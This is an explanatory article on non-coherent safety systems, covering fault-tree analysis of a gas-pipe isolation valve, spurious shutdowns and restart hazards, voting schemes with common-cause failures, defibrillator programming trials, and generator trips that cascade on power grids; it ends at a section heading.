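# Engineering cases where a functioning safety component raised accident risk

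## How a working part can cause a system to fail

A safety component is a part of a plant, machine or vehicle that is meant to prevent an accident or limit the damage from one. Examples include shutdown systems, relief valves, emergency brakes and interlocks (devices that block an action until set conditions are met). Engineers mostly worry that such a part will fail to act when needed. In most systems, a safety component that does act makes the system no worse, and most safety analysis assumes this. In some systems, however, a safety component that works exactly as designed makes an accident more likely. Reliability engineers call these systems non-coherent and have worked on methods for analysing them since at least the late 1970s.

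### Fault trees and coherence

The usual tool for this kind of analysis is the fault tree, a diagram that traces an accident back to the combinations of events that cause it. Jahanian (2025), in *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis*, dates the method to 1961, when engineers applied it to a missile launch control system. The analyst writes the accident at the top (the "top event") and works down through its causes until only basic events remain, usually failures of single parts. Gates join the levels. An AND gate's output occurs only if all its inputs occur. For example, two shutoff valves in series let gas through only if both stick open. An OR gate needs only one input. The analyst then extracts the minimal cut sets, the smallest groups of failures that together produce the top event. Jahanian's main example is a shutdown function with three sensors, a logic solver, a relay and two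 valves. Its tree has seven minimal cut sets, each a pair of failures.

The output of a third gate, NOT, occurs when its input does not. The original method had no NOT gate, and many analysts still don't use one. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) defines standard trees without negation and notes that a failed system therefore stays failed if more failures occur. *Quantum Fault Trees and Minimal Cut Sets Identification* (2024) leaves trees with NOT gates out of its analysis, which excludes cases like its example of a pump failure that prevents an explosion by stopping fuel from reaching a failing engine.

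The mathematical form of a fault tree is its structure function. Give each part i a variable xᵢ that equals 1 if the part has failed and 0 if it works, and let φ(x) equal 1 if the whole system has failed and 0 if it works. (Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews, in *Analysis of Non-coherent Fault Trees Using Ternary Decision Diagrams*, use this convention; other authors swap the 0 and the 1.) Write φ(1ᵢ, x) for the state of the system when part i has failed and the other parts are in state x, and φ(0ᵢ, x) for its state when part i works. A system is coherent if it meets two conditions. One is relevance, which requires that every part matter somewhere:

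φ(1ᵢ, x) ≠ φ(0ᵢ, x) for at least one x.

The other is monotonicity, which requires that no part's failure ever improve matters:

φ(1ᵢ, x) ≥ φ(0ᵢ, x) for every i and every x.

Monotonicity matters more than relevance. *Simple repair policies and decompositions for semi-coherent systems with simultaneous failures* (2026) drops relevance and keeps monotonicity, excluding only the trivial systems that always work or never do. When monotonicity fails, there is a part i and a state of the other parts for which the system works if i is broken and fails if i works. Repairing i can then cause an accident, and a breakdown of i can restore a system that has already failed.

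### The gas leak

The standard example comes from John Andrews, a reliability engineer at Loughborough University, and Jahanian retells it in a simplified form. High-pressure gas flows through a pipe with an isolation valve partway along. If the pipe leaks beyond the valve, a detection system closes the valve. If the valve sticks open, gas keeps escaping and explodes if something ignites it. If the valve closes, it cuts off gas to the leak, but gas still arriving from upstream raises the pressure in front of the valve. Because closing the isolation valve creates this danger, that stretch of pipe has a relief valve that opens and vents the gas to a safe place. If the relief valve fails, the pipe bursts beside a permanent ignition source. *Importance Measures for Non-Coherent-System Analysis* (Beeson and Andrews, 2003) describes the physical mechanism as a "hammer effect" of the gas on the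 closed valve.

Four probabilities describe the system:

- L, that a leak occurs
- V, that the isolation valve fails to close
- I, that an ignition source sets off gas escaping from the leak
- R, that the relief valve fails to open

An explosion needs a leak, and then one of two sequences. Either the valve stays open and the gas ignites, with probability V·I, or the valve closes and the relief valve fails, with probability (1 − V)·R. The valve cannot both close and stay open, so the two simply add:

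Q = L[V·I + (1 − V)·R].

To see what the isolation valve contributes, differentiate with respect to its failure probability:

dQ/dV = L(I − R).

When R is smaller than I, this is positive, so a less reliable isolation valve means more explosions. When R is larger than I, it is negative, and any improvement in the valve's reliability raises the risk.

Jahanian sets all four probabilities to 0.05, which gives Q = 0.0025. Because I and R are then equal, Q is the same whether the valve is perfect or missing. If ignition near the leak is less likely, with I = 0.01 and the rest unchanged, then Q = 0.05 × (0.0005 + 0.0475) = 0.0024. Removing the isolation valve, which amounts to setting V = 1, lowers Q to 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005, so the pipe is almost five times as likely to explode with the valve as without it.

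The model makes the bare pipe look safer than a real one would be. It counts only explosions, so it leaves out the large amount of gas the operator would lose. It also gives ignition a fixed probability, I, however long the gas escapes. A leak that nobody isolates keeps releasing gas into the area, so I would rise with time. These simplifications don't change the condition that the valve helps or not depending on how R compares with I, and neither is a property of the valve.

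### Acting against not acting

The same comparison works for any safety device. A situation in which a safety function is needed is a demand, and a failure to act in that situation is a failure on demand. Let p be the chance that the device does not act. Let b be the probability of an accident if it does not act, and a the probability of an accident if it does. Then

risk = p·b + (1 − p)·a.

Making the device more reliable lowers p, and each unit decrease in p changes the risk by a − b. The device helps when a is smaller than b and harms when a is larger. Once the gas leak has started, p is V, b is I and a is R.

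Both probabilities must refer to the same situations, which is harder to ensure with accident records than with a formula. Emergency systems act when an accident is already likely, so comparing accident rates after a device acted with rates when it stayed idle will make the device look dangerous even if it saves lives every time. Calculating b requires an estimate of what would have happened in those same situations had the device done nothing.

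A system can also be non-coherent without the safety device doing harm overall. One state in which the working device causes an accident is enough to make the system non-coherent, but the device does harm overall only if such states outweigh those in which it prevents one. Remenyte-Prescott and Andrews give an example that shows this, though they don't draw the conclusion themselves. Car A approaches a red light with car B behind it, while car C crosses on green. If A fails to stop and C keeps going, they collide. If A stops and B does not, B runs into the back of A. The system is non-coherent because, when B fails to stop and C is absent from the crossing, A's correct braking causes the only collision. Braking is still the safer choice for A, because b, the chance that C continues, is close to 1, and a, the chance that B fails to stop, is small.

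### Prime implicants

Minimal cut sets list failures only, so they cannot describe an accident that needs some part to be working. Their replacement in a non-coherent system is the prime implicant, a smallest combination of working and failed parts that is enough to cause the accident. Writing ¬V for "the isolation valve works", the fault tree for the gas leak yields two directly:

- {L, V, I}: leak, valve stuck open, ignition
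- {L, ¬V, R}: leak, valve closes, relief valve fails

A third combination is {L, R, I}. If the gas leaks while the relief valve has failed and an ignition source is active near the leak, the explosion follows whether or not the isolation valve closes. Ordinary simplification of the tree misses this combination, so analysts call it a "hidden" prime implicant and recover it with the consensus law of Boolean algebra. Under this law, if A together with B causes the accident, and the absence of A together with C also causes it, then B and C together cause it whether or not A is present. Beeson and Andrews's fuller version of the pipe example separates leaks in the pipe from leaks at a flange, and the valve from its controller. It has eight prime implicants, two of which are hidden.

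Jahanian regards {L, R, I} as correct but of little practical use, since the state of the isolation valve becomes known before anyone needs to consider the relief valve. That is reasonable as an account of how an accident unfolds, but the hidden combination still affects the arithmetic, as the importance calculation below shows.

Including working parts in the list can also make the standard shortcuts for calculating probabilities unreliable. Engineers rarely compute the exact probability of a large tree. They use formulas that give an upper bound, and the proofs of those bounds assume coherence. In Jahanian's figures, one such formula returns 0.002494, which is below the exact value of 0.0025. The formula subtracts a little for overlap between the two explosion sequences, but they cannot overlap because one needs the valve open and the other needs it closed. The error of a quarter of one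 per cent is harmless here, but Jahanian warns that it may be considerable in large models.

### Which parts matter, and in which direction

In 1969 the statistician Z. W. Birnbaum proposed a measure that helps engineers with limited budgets decide which part of a system to improve. It is the probability that a part is critical, meaning that the rest of the system is in a state where the part's failure would cause the whole system to fail. Many later measures build on it. In a coherent system, only the failure of parts can cause the system to fail. Andrews and Beeson (2003), in *Birnbaum's Measure of Component Importance for Noncoherent Systems*, pointed out that repairs can also do so in a non-coherent system, and they split the measure in two. A part is failure-critical if its failure would cause a working system to fail, and repair-critical if its repair would.

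For the isolation valve the two come out as follows:

failure-critical = L·I·(1 − R) = 0.05 × 0.01 × 0.95 = 0.000475

repair-critical = L·R·(1 − I) = 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.002475

The first covers a leak with an ignition source nearby and a working relief valve, where only a closed isolation valve prevents an explosion. The second covers a leak with a failed relief valve and no ignition source nearby, where the plant is safe only while the isolation valve stays stuck open. The factors (1 − R) and (1 − I) exclude the states in which the relief valve has failed and an ignition source is active, because the pipe then explodes whether the isolation valve is open or closed. These states are the hidden prime implicant, and an analyst who left it out would overstate both numbers.

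The first figure minus the second is −0.002, which equals L(I − R), the derivative given earlier. Birnbaum's original formula would give only this net figure. The two separate figures show that either the valve's working or its failure can cause the explosion, and that, with these numbers, states in which its working does so are about five times as likely as states in which its failure does. P. S. Jackson had tried to extend Birnbaum's measure in 1983, but when Andrews and Beeson checked that version by listing every state of a three-part system, they found that it got both the values and the ranking of the parts wrong.

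Andrews and Beeson advise against making a part less available because it has high repair-criticality. They tell engineers to reduce the likelihood of the conditions that make the working part hazardous, and to time repairs so that the other failed parts are restored first. On the gas pipe, this means working on the relief valve or moving the permanent ignition source. With R at 0.05, the isolation valve made the risk five times what it would be without that valve. If better maintenance lowers R to 0.001, Q drops to 0.0000725, about a seventh of the risk without the isolation valve.

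This advice is good wherever someone can change R, but it does not follow from the mathematics. If the relief valve cannot be improved and the ignition source cannot be moved, the formula gives a lower explosion risk without the isolation valve. The reason for keeping it would then have to be something else it does, such as limiting how much gas escapes.

Prime implicants also show the order in which to repair a system that cannot shut down for maintenance. *Non-coherent Modelling in Compositional Fault Tree Analysis* (Sharvia and Papadopoulos, 2008) uses the combination {A, B, ¬C}, in which A and B have failed and C works. If all three are broken, the crew should repair C last, because repairing it first would complete the combination and cause the accident. If A and B fail while C is still running, the operator may be able to prevent the accident by disabling C. Johnston and Matthews, who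 reviewed the field for the UK Atomic Energy Authority in 1983, called such a state an "island of success". They give the example of a damaged oil pipe, which leaks only if its supply is still working, so the remedy is to cut the supply. A fault tree without the NOT term shows only that a damaged pipe leaks, which doesn't prompt a designer to add an automatic cutoff.

### The objection from bad design

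Many engineers distrust the idea that a working part can contribute to a failure. Andrews and Beeson themselves acknowledge that, intuitively, a design that allows this is a bad design. Sharvia and Papadopoulos report that for years the prevailing advice was to fix the design and leave the NOT gate out of the tree. A related complaint is that non-coherence is an artefact of modelling. A part works nearly all the time, so the probability of ¬V is close to 1, and an analyst can delete it from {L, ¬V, R}, keep {L, R}, and return to an ordinary coherent tree with almost no loss of accuracy. Engineers call this the coherent approximation.

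The complaint about artefacts is right in a good number of cases. Jahanian describes a gas turbine that runs for a few hours a day and has a monitor to catch over-speed. If the monitor fails while the turbine is running, people may die; if it fails while the turbine is idle, the result is a delay. An analyst may use a NOT gate only to exclude the idle hours, in which case no working component is causing harm. Sharvia and Papadopoulos work through a backup system whose two input channels feed a calculation. If one channel stops sending data, the output is wrong, and if both stop, there is no output. In the fault tree for "wrong output", the second failure makes the top event disappear, but the system has only moved from one kind of failure to another. They note that in a braking system, a wrong amount of braking may be better than none.

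Andrews's best-known reply relies on systems that perform several tasks. A gas detection system, for example, has two detectors, a logic unit, a lamp and siren for the operator, and two relays, one to shut down the process and one to cut electrical power to the affected area. Andrews asks how likely it is that the operator gets the warning while both the shutdown and the power cut fail. For that to happen, both relays must have failed, and the siren, the logic unit and at least one detector must be working. If the fault tree leaves out the working parts, it produces "false" cut sets, which include cases where the logic unit has also failed and the operator hears nothing, an emergency with different consequences.

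This shows that NOT gates can be necessary, but not that a working siren is dangerous. Andrews and Beeson calculate that the siren and the logic unit are repair-critical, and conclude that it is vital not to repair them while they are in that condition. Taken literally, their conclusion means that a crew facing a gas leak with both relays failed should leave the siren broken. The calculation gives this result only because its top event is one of several possible outcomes, and a silent siren surely leads to a worse one. Repair-criticality is a reason to delay a repair only when the top event covers everything the crew wants to avoid.

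The gas pipe example passes that test, at least for explosions, because both sequences end in one. The table shows how much error the coherent approximation can introduce in this example by comparing the exact risk with the risk after deleting ¬V, for I = 0.01 and L = R = 0.05.

| Isolation valve | Exact risk | Coherent approximation |
|---|---|---|
| Always closes (V = 0) | 0.00250 | 0.00250 |
| Fails one time in twenty (V = 0.05) | 0.00240 | 0.00252 |
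| Absent (V = 1) | 0.00050 | 0.00298 |

For the plant as built, the approximation overestimates the risk by about 5 per cent, which is acceptable if an engineer needs only the total. It is not acceptable for deciding whether to spend money on the valve, because a better valve always lowers the risk in the right-hand column but always raises it in the exact column. Even though the valve works 95 per cent of the time, deleting the term for its success removes the one piece of information that bears on the decision. In some conditions, the chance that a part works is far below 1. Sharvia and Papadopoulos give the example of an electrical supply in a storm.

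The pipe's designers had already seen the problem, so they included a relief valve. It helps, but the system is still non-coherent, because any relief valve fails sometimes, and as long as R is above zero there is a state in which closing the isolation valve causes the explosion. The plant has to starve the leak and also keep the upstream pressure down. Closing the isolation valve starves the leak but raises the upstream pressure, and making that valve more reliable doesn't change this. It is fair to call a system badly designed if a exceeds b and someone could have changed that. But non-coherence alone doesn't make a design bad, since the red light is non-coherent too.

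### What "functioning" can mean

The isolation valve on the gas pipe responds to a genuine demand, and its side effect causes the damage. This is the clearest sense in which a functioning part can cause an accident. Event trees start from a disturbance and branch on whether each safety function succeeds or fails, and they need the same success terms to represent this case. Two other situations are also described as a safety component that worked, each with a different a and b.

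An interlock may work correctly and still block an action that turns out to be needed. For example, an interlock might keep a cooling pump from starting until the oil pressure in its bearings reaches a set level. This normally protects the pump, but in an emergency the operators might be willing to ruin the pump for ten minutes of cooling, and the interlock would prevent them from starting it. Here the interlock "acts" by blocking the pump, so a is the probability of an accident with the pump blocked, and b is the probability with the pump allowed to run. The designer who set the rule compared a damaged pump with an idle one and did not consider the loss of cooling.

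A safety function may also act when there is no demand, which engineers call a spurious trip. The sensor that sent the false signal has often malfunctioned, but the rest of the chain has worked correctly. The logic received a reading beyond its limit, the valves closed, and the plant went to its safe state, the stopped or closed condition that the designers chose. An accident that follows requires both the false signal and the successful shutdown, so its prime implicant mixes failed and working parts, as {L, ¬V, R} does. With no disturbance to protect against, b is close to zero, so any danger in the shutdown itself is added risk with nothing to offset it. The total added risk depends on how often such trips happen.

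## Shutdowns that happen when nothing is wrong

How often a safety function trips without cause depends on what one counts as a trip. A false reading from one sensor may produce nothing more than an alarm, or it may stop an entire plant. Lundteigen and Rausand (2008), in *Spurious activation of safety instrumented systems in the oil and gas industry*, separated three events that engineers often run together under names such as "nuisance trip" or "false trip":

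- Spurious operation: one element of the safety system, such as a sensor or a valve, activates without a demand.
- Spurious trip: enough elements activate for the system to carry out its whole safety function without a demand.
- Spurious shutdown: the process itself stops, partly or completely, without a demand.

A vessel might have three pressure sensors, any two of which can trigger a shutdown. If one sensor wrongly reads high, this is called a spurious operation, and the plant keeps running. If a second sensor also wrongly reads high before the first is repaired, the shutdown function trips. IADC Lexicon's *Critical Safe Failure* gives a definition from the standards body ISO that classes the same sensor fault as safe when it comes first and critical when it comes second. A process can also shut down spuriously without a trip, for instance because a pump breaks.

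Lundteigen and Rausand's teaching slides, *Spurious Operation and Spurious Trips*, list many causes of false trips. An element may fail because of poor quality, bad installation or a harsh environment. A detector may respond to something that doesn't call for a shutdown, such as reflected sunlight that looks like a fire or the real flame of a welder's torch. Maintenance staff may make a mistake, or a shared power supply may fail. Some systems also trip when their diagnostics find a dangerous fault, so better diagnostics can cause more trips.

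Several of these causes produce a trip only because of "fail-safe" design. *Spurious activation analysis of safety-instrumented systems* (2016) explains that most safety systems are designed to shut down when they lose power or when certain components fail, as well as in a real upset. For example, compressed air may hold a shutdown valve open against a spring, so that the valve closes if the air supply fails. Without the spring, a loss of air would leave the plant running with a valve that cannot close. A visible shutdown is usually better than a failure that stays hidden until the valve is needed, but it means that a broken air line stops production.

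IEC 61508, the general international standard for electronic safety systems, classes spurious trips as "safe failures" because they put the equipment into its safe state. The IADC Lexicon's entry *Safe Failure*, following ISO, adds that a failure is safe only in relation to a given safety function. Lundteigen and Rausand mention two trips that are themselves hazards. An airbag can inflate during normal driving, and a valve can close the outlet of a production separator, the vessel that splits a well's output into oil, gas and water, while fluid keeps flowing in.

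### From a needless shutdown to an accident

In other cases the shutdown goes as planned and the danger comes later. Stopping and starting stress equipment more than steady running does. In a summary of its technical report on safety-system reliability, ISO (2016) notes that pressure can also rise after a shutdown in oil and gas production. It also warns that more trips mean more restarts, "where accidents often occur".

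Restarting a plant is hazardous for fairly ordinary reasons. *Startup Hazards* (2005), a bulletin from CCPS, an industry body for chemical process safety, lists inexact instructions, little practice, and unusual plant conditions, such as empty feed tanks or manual valves in the wrong position. Managers also want production back, and the operators may have worked long hours during the stoppage.

The danger of startup is harder to measure. The most quoted figure is that process safety incidents happen five times more often during startup than during normal operation. It comes from a digest by the CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, which took it from a 1995 CCPS guideline. The guideline had taken it from a 1992 survey of large property losses. The digest also cites CCPS for the claim that most incidents happen during startup. The two claims conflict if "five times" is a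 rate per hour, because a plant that spent 2 per cent of its time starting up would then have only about 9 per cent of its incidents during startup.

Other counts vary with what they include:

- CCPS found that 3 of the 38 major incidents the CSB had investigated since 1998 occurred while continuous equipment was starting up. Those three killed 22 people and injured more than 170. The count leaves out batch processes and maintenance after power cuts.
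- A 2010 study of refineries, which the CSB cites, put half of all incidents in startups, shutdowns and other infrequent operations.
- Clarke (2022), in *The Hazards of Transient Operations*, reports an insurance-industry analysis of very large oil, gas and petrochemical losses. Failures of operation caused 57 per cent of them, and 63 per cent of those happened during transitions such as startup, shutdown or switching equipment. That makes about 36 per cent of all the losses. Startup was the most common setting.

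This evidence supports the view that startup is more dangerous than steady running, but it doesn't give the risk of a false trip. The accident counts mix restarts after a trip with restarts after planned maintenance. EPA's *Risk of Chemical Accidents During Process Startup* (2021) includes an example of a restart after maintenance, which led to a refinery fire at Wood River, Illinois, in 2019. The counts also aren't divided by the number of restarts, so they don't show how likely one restart is to end in an accident.

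In November 2014 an insecticide process at DuPont's plant in La Porte, Texas, shut down, and methyl mercaptan formed a solid plug in a pipe. After looking for the plug for several days, staff warmed the pipe with hot water and opened valves to a vent line to relieve the pressure. When the plug began to dissolve, liquid ran into the vent line and out through open drains into a building, where the release killed four workers. According to the EPA, DuPont had identified the plugging in a hazard study three years earlier but made no recommendation for dealing with it. Whatever its cause, the shutdown left staff improvising manual work on a plant that no longer behaved as usual.

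A stopped plant can be dangerous even if nobody touches it. In 2002, a distillation column at First Chemical in Pascagoula, Mississippi, had been idle for five weeks with 1,200 gallons of a reactive chemical inside. Steam leaked through manual valves and heated the chemical until it decomposed and exploded, injuring three workers.

Frequent false trips can also lead operators to switch the safety function off. Ye (2020), in *Deriving Spurious Trip Rate Formulae*, warns that operators who stop trusting a function may bypass it temporarily or permanently. The function is then absent when a real demand comes. The 2004 explosion at Formosa Plastics in Illiopolis, Illinois, which killed five people, shows the danger of a convenient bypass, although false trips played no known part in it. An interlock kept each reactor's bottom valve shut while the reactor was under pressure, and the plant had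 air hoses ready for overriding it in an emergency. According to Clarke, an operator apparently mistook a running reactor for one due for cleaning, overrode the interlock and released a flammable cloud.

Reducing the number of trips also has a drawback, though smaller than the benefit, because operators get less practice at handling them. Clarke points out that operators of a well-controlled plant may work for years without seeing an emergency or a restart. Halving the number of trips may therefore not quite halve the harm they do. Clarke's remedy is yearly testing and drills, preferably on a simulator.

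IEC 61511, the safety-system standard for the process industries, requires designers to state a "maximum allowable spurious trip rate" for each safety function. Ye finds that engineers often ignore the requirement, partly because they think of trips as safe and partly because neither IEC 61511 nor IEC 61508 gives a formula for the rate.

### Voting

Designers can change the trip rate through voting. A safety function may have several channels that can each detect the danger separately, and a voting rule sets how many must send a trip signal before the function acts. A single channel uses one-of-one voting. One-of-two voting requires a signal from either of two channels, and two-of-three voting requires signals from at least two of three.

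Let λ be the yearly rate of dangerous failures in each channel, meaning hidden faults that would stop it from responding to a demand. Let T be the time between tests in years, s the yearly rate at which each channel falsely calls for a shutdown, and r the average time, also in years, to repair a channel that has done so. If failures are independent and rare, Ye's formulas reduce to these:

| Voting | Probability of failure on demand | Spurious trips per year |
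|---|---|---|
| One of one | λT/2 | s |
| One of two | (λT)²/3 | 2s |
| Two of three | (λT)² | 6s²r |

The middle column comes from averaging the probability of failure over the time between tests. At a time t after a test, the probability that a channel has failed is about λt, which averages λT/2 from 0 to T. A one-of-two function fails only if both channels have failed, which has probability (λt)² and averages (λT)²/3. A two-of-three function fails if any two channels have failed, and three channels make three pairs, so its average is three times as large.

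If each channel gives false signals at rate s and takes time r to repair, a one-of-two function has a false trip rate of 2s, because either channel can trip it alone. A two-of-three function trips falsely only if a second channel gives a false signal while the first is being repaired. The first signal can come from any of the three channels, at rate 3s, and one of the other two follows during the repair with probability 2sr, so the false trip rate is 6s²r.

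Adding a second channel under one-of-two voting makes a system more likely to shut down when it should, but doubles the number of false shutdowns. For example, if a pipe has two valves in series, either one can stop the flow in an emergency, and either can also stop it by mistake. Two-of-three voting can tolerate one faulty channel, whether that channel fails to trip or trips by mistake.

### When a second channel raises the risk

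Suppose each channel has 0.01 dangerous failures and 0.02 false trips a year, and the plant tests it yearly. Demands come once every ten years, and every missed demand causes an accident.

With one channel, the probability of failure on demand is 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.005. At 0.1 demands a year, this gives 0.0005 accidents a year, or one every 2,000 years. A second channel under one-of-two voting cuts the probability to 0.01²/3, or about 0.000033, and accidents to about 0.000003 a year. It also raises false trips from 0.02 to 0.04 a year.

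The second channel thus prevents about 0.0005 accidents a year but adds 0.02 trips a year, or about 40 trips for each accident prevented. If more than about one in 40 of these trips leads to an equally bad accident, the second channel raises the total risk.

A plant where one trip in 40 ended in disaster would be exceptionally dangerous, so with these numbers the second channel is probably worth having. But the break-even point depends on how often demands occur and how severe the accidents are. If demands come once a century instead of once a decade, the second channel prevents only a tenth as many accidents but adds just as many trips, and the break-even point falls to about 1 in 400. If an accident after a trip does a tenth of the damage of a missed demand, the break-even point in the original example rises to 1 in 4.

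While operators have the function switched off, every demand causes an accident, and demands occur at a rate of 0.1 a year. Two days of bypass each year therefore add about 0.00055 accidents, slightly more than the single channel's missed demands cause in the whole year. If extra trips from a second channel lead operators to bypass the function for those two days, the added accidents cancel the second channel's benefit.

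In theory, two-of-three voting removes the dilemma. Its probability of failure on demand is 0.0001, which gives 0.00001 accidents a year. If a repair takes 100 hours, which Ye treats as high, false trips fall to about 0.00003 a year, or fewer than one every 30,000 years. A real plant is unlikely to achieve this rate, because the formula assumes that the channels fail independently.

### What common causes change

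A common-cause failure disables or triggers several channels at once. Engineers usually model this by assuming that a fraction β of each channel's failures affects all the channels together. This adds βλT/2 to the probability of failure on demand for both one-of-two and two-of-three voting, and βs to the trip rate for two-of-three. The contribution from independent failures shrinks slightly. The table gives the results for the same plant with an illustrative β of 5 per cent.

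| Voting | Accidents from missed demands per year, independent channels | Same, with 5% common causes | False trips per year, independent channels | Same, with 5% common causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One of one | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| One of two | 0.000003 | 0.000028 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Two of three | 0.00001 | 0.000034 | 0.00003 | 0.001 |

Common causes now account for most missed demands under both voting rules and for nearly all two-of-three trips. One-of-two voting prevents only about 0.000006 more accidents a year by missing fewer demands, and it has almost 40 times as many false trips. Two-of-three voting is safer if more than about one trip in 6,500 leads to an equally bad accident. That condition is far easier to meet than one in 40, so there is a strong case for the third channel wherever a shutdown carries any real danger.

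The value of β is the least reliable part of this calculation. According to *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, few people have systematically studied common-cause failures in the field outside the nuclear industry. Lundteigen and Rausand add that the β for dangerous failures may not apply to false trips. A stuck actuator, for example, can keep a valve from closing but can't make it close early. Published formulas also differ. One Norwegian method doubles the common-cause term for two-of-three voting, which would put the trip rate here at 0.002 a year.

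Voting among sensors also doesn't prevent trips that start elsewhere. The trip rate of the whole function is the sum of the rates for its sensors, logic unit and valves. Ye's example has three sensors under two-of-three voting but two shutdown valves in series, so the flow still stops if either valve closes spuriously. Voting can't prevent a false trip either when the same welding torch sets off all three flame detectors.

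### A randomised trial of acting less often

The break-even calculation requires the probability that a needless action causes serious harm, and industrial accident records don't provide it. Doctors have come closer to measuring it because they can randomly assign patients to different settings of the same safety device.

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator (ICD) monitors the heart and treats dangerously fast rhythms that start in its lower chambers, the ventricles. It first tries a short burst of rapid pacing, which is painless, and gives an electric shock if that fails. The device saves lives in the right patients. *Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Tachycardia Therapies* (Leong, Arnold and Whinnett, 2024) describes a large trial in which patients with an ICD had 23 per cent lower mortality over five years than patients on placebo. But an ICD can mistake a fast rhythm from the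 upper chambers for a dangerous one and treat it. Cardiologists call this inappropriate therapy, and it is the equivalent of a spurious trip.

The MADIT-RIT trial, which Arthur Moss presented in November 2012, tested whether an ICD should wait longer before treating a rhythm or ignore slower rhythms. It enrolled 1,500 high-risk patients who had never had a dangerous ventricular rhythm. The settings and results below come from the American College of Cardiology's *Multicenter Automatic Defibrillator Implantation Trial–Reduce Inappropriate Therapy* (2012). The therapy percentages refer to each patient's first therapy.

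| | Conventional | High-rate | Delayed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients | 514 | 500 | 486 |
| Wait before treating 170–199 beats a minute | 2.5 seconds | no treatment | 60 seconds |
| Wait before treating 200 or more | 1 second | 2.5 seconds | 12 seconds (2.5 from 250) |
| Inappropriate therapy | 20% | 4% | 5% |
| of which pacing | 17% | 2% | 3% |
| of which shocks | 4% | 2% | 3% |
| Appropriate therapy | 22% | 9% | 6% |
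| Fainting | 4.5% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Deaths | 6.6% | 3.2% | 4.3% |

The high-rate setting roughly halved the risk of death (hazard ratio 0.45, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 0.85). The delayed setting reduced it less, and that reduction could have been due to chance (hazard ratio 0.56, 0.30 to 1.02). Patients didn't faint more often, as they might have if the devices had been missing dangerous rhythms. Appropriate therapy fell by more than half, which suggests that many of the slower ventricular rhythms would have stopped by themselves. Bruce Wilkoff of the Cleveland Clinic, quoted in *AHA*, Stuart's news report on the trial, advised doctors to wait for certainty and accept that devices will miss some important rhythms.

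Later evidence supports the effect on deaths. *Impact of programming strategies aimed at reducing nonessential implantable cardioverter defibrillator therapies* (2014) pooled six studies with 7,687 patients and found 30 per cent lower mortality with settings that reduced therapy. The reduction was 26 per cent in the four randomised trials alone, which included MADIT-RIT. Again, fainting did not increase. But a weaker single-centre study, *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming*, compared reprogrammed patients with earlier ones and found fewer inappropriate therapies but similar mortality.

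The avoided shocks are unlikely to explain the whole difference in deaths in MADIT-RIT. The percentages correspond to about 34 deaths under conventional settings and 16 under high-rate settings, a difference of 18. The American College of Cardiology's *Review of Reduction in Inappropriate Therapy and Mortality with ICD Programming (MADIT-RIT)* (2014) puts inappropriate shocks over the whole trial at 31 and 14, a difference of 17, and appropriate shocks hardly changed. Nearly every avoided shock would have had to be fatal to account for all the additional deaths.

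Ruwald, Schuger and colleagues (2014), in *Mortality Reduction In Relation To ICD Programming In MADIT-RIT*, analysed the trial's 71 deaths to look for the cause of the extra deaths under conventional programming. Patients who had received inappropriate therapy were 2.6 times as likely to die as those who had not. For appropriate shocks the ratio was 6.3, but patients who need a shock usually have sicker hearts. Conventional programming still doubled the risk of death compared with high-rate programming when the analysis accounted for the therapies patients had received. Without any adjustment, the ratio was about 2.2. If the therapies had caused the extra deaths, accounting for them should have removed much more of the difference, although 71 deaths are too few to be sure.

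Other ways of preventing shocks haven't clearly saved lives either. *Implantable cardioverter-defibrillator shock prevention does not reduce mortality* (Ha, Ham and colleagues, 2012) reviewed 17 randomised trials with 5,875 patients. Drugs cut the odds of a shock by 41 per cent, and catheter ablation, which destroys the heart tissue that starts the abnormal rhythm, cut them by 65 per cent. Neither significantly reduced deaths. This is weaker evidence than it first appears, because the drugs may do harm that cancels out a benefit from fewer shocks, and the ablation trials were too imprecise to rule out a large benefit.

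The best test of the shock explanation is APPRAISE ATP, a 2024 randomised trial summarised in the American College of Cardiology's *Assessment of Primary Prevention Patients Receiving an ICD–Systematic Evaluation of ATP* (2024). In 1,302 patients the ICD was set to deliver one burst of pacing before any shock, and in 1,293 it was set to deliver shocks only. Delivering pacing first lowered the risk of a first inappropriate shock by about a third, but deaths were, if anything, slightly more common (15.1 against 13.5 per cent over five years, a difference that could be chance). Avoided shocks therefore probably don't explain the lower mortality in MADIT-RIT.

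The reduction in pacing may better explain the drop in deaths, because pacing fell much further than shocks did. The 2014 review of MADIT-RIT raised this possibility, and APPRAISE ATP gives it some support. Pacing stopped the fast rhythm in 54 per cent of cases but sped it up in 3.7 per cent, and clusters of dangerous rhythms were more than twice as common in the pacing group. However, Ruwald and colleagues found no extra deaths among patients whose only therapy was appropriate pacing, though their result was too imprecise to rule out a near-tripling of the risk. The trials give good evidence that setting an ICD to act less readily saves lives, but the reason is still uncertain.

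## Protective shutdowns that endanger the larger system

A shutdown can also cause an accident when something really is wrong. Most large machines have protection that stops them before they suffer damage. A relay (an automatic switch) disconnects a generator if the voltage gets too high, and a pressure switch stops an engine if its oil pressure falls too low. These devices respond only to the condition of one machine, regardless of what depends on it. If a power grid or a ship in a storm needs that machine, stopping it protects the machine but endangers the grid or the ship. The shutdown can also strain the remaining machines until their protection stops them too.

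The owner of a machine and the people who depend on it may want different protection settings. Suppose a generator that stays connected during a voltage surge has a 10 per cent chance of €20 million in damage, while disconnecting it adds 1 percentage point to the chance of a blackout that would cost the country €1 billion. On average, disconnecting saves the owner €2 million but costs the country €10 million.

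Whether one trip sets off others depends on how much it worsens conditions and how close the other machines are to their limits. For example, a group of generators might be set to disconnect at 435 kilovolts (kV), 436 kV, 437 kV and so on. When the voltage reaches 435 kV, the first one disconnects. If each disconnection raises the voltage by 1.5 kV, it climbs to 436.5 kV, which disconnects the next generator, then to 438 kV, and soon the whole group has disconnected. If each disconnection adds only 0.8 kV, the voltage stops at 435.8 kV and the grid loses one generator.

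### Voltage and reactive power

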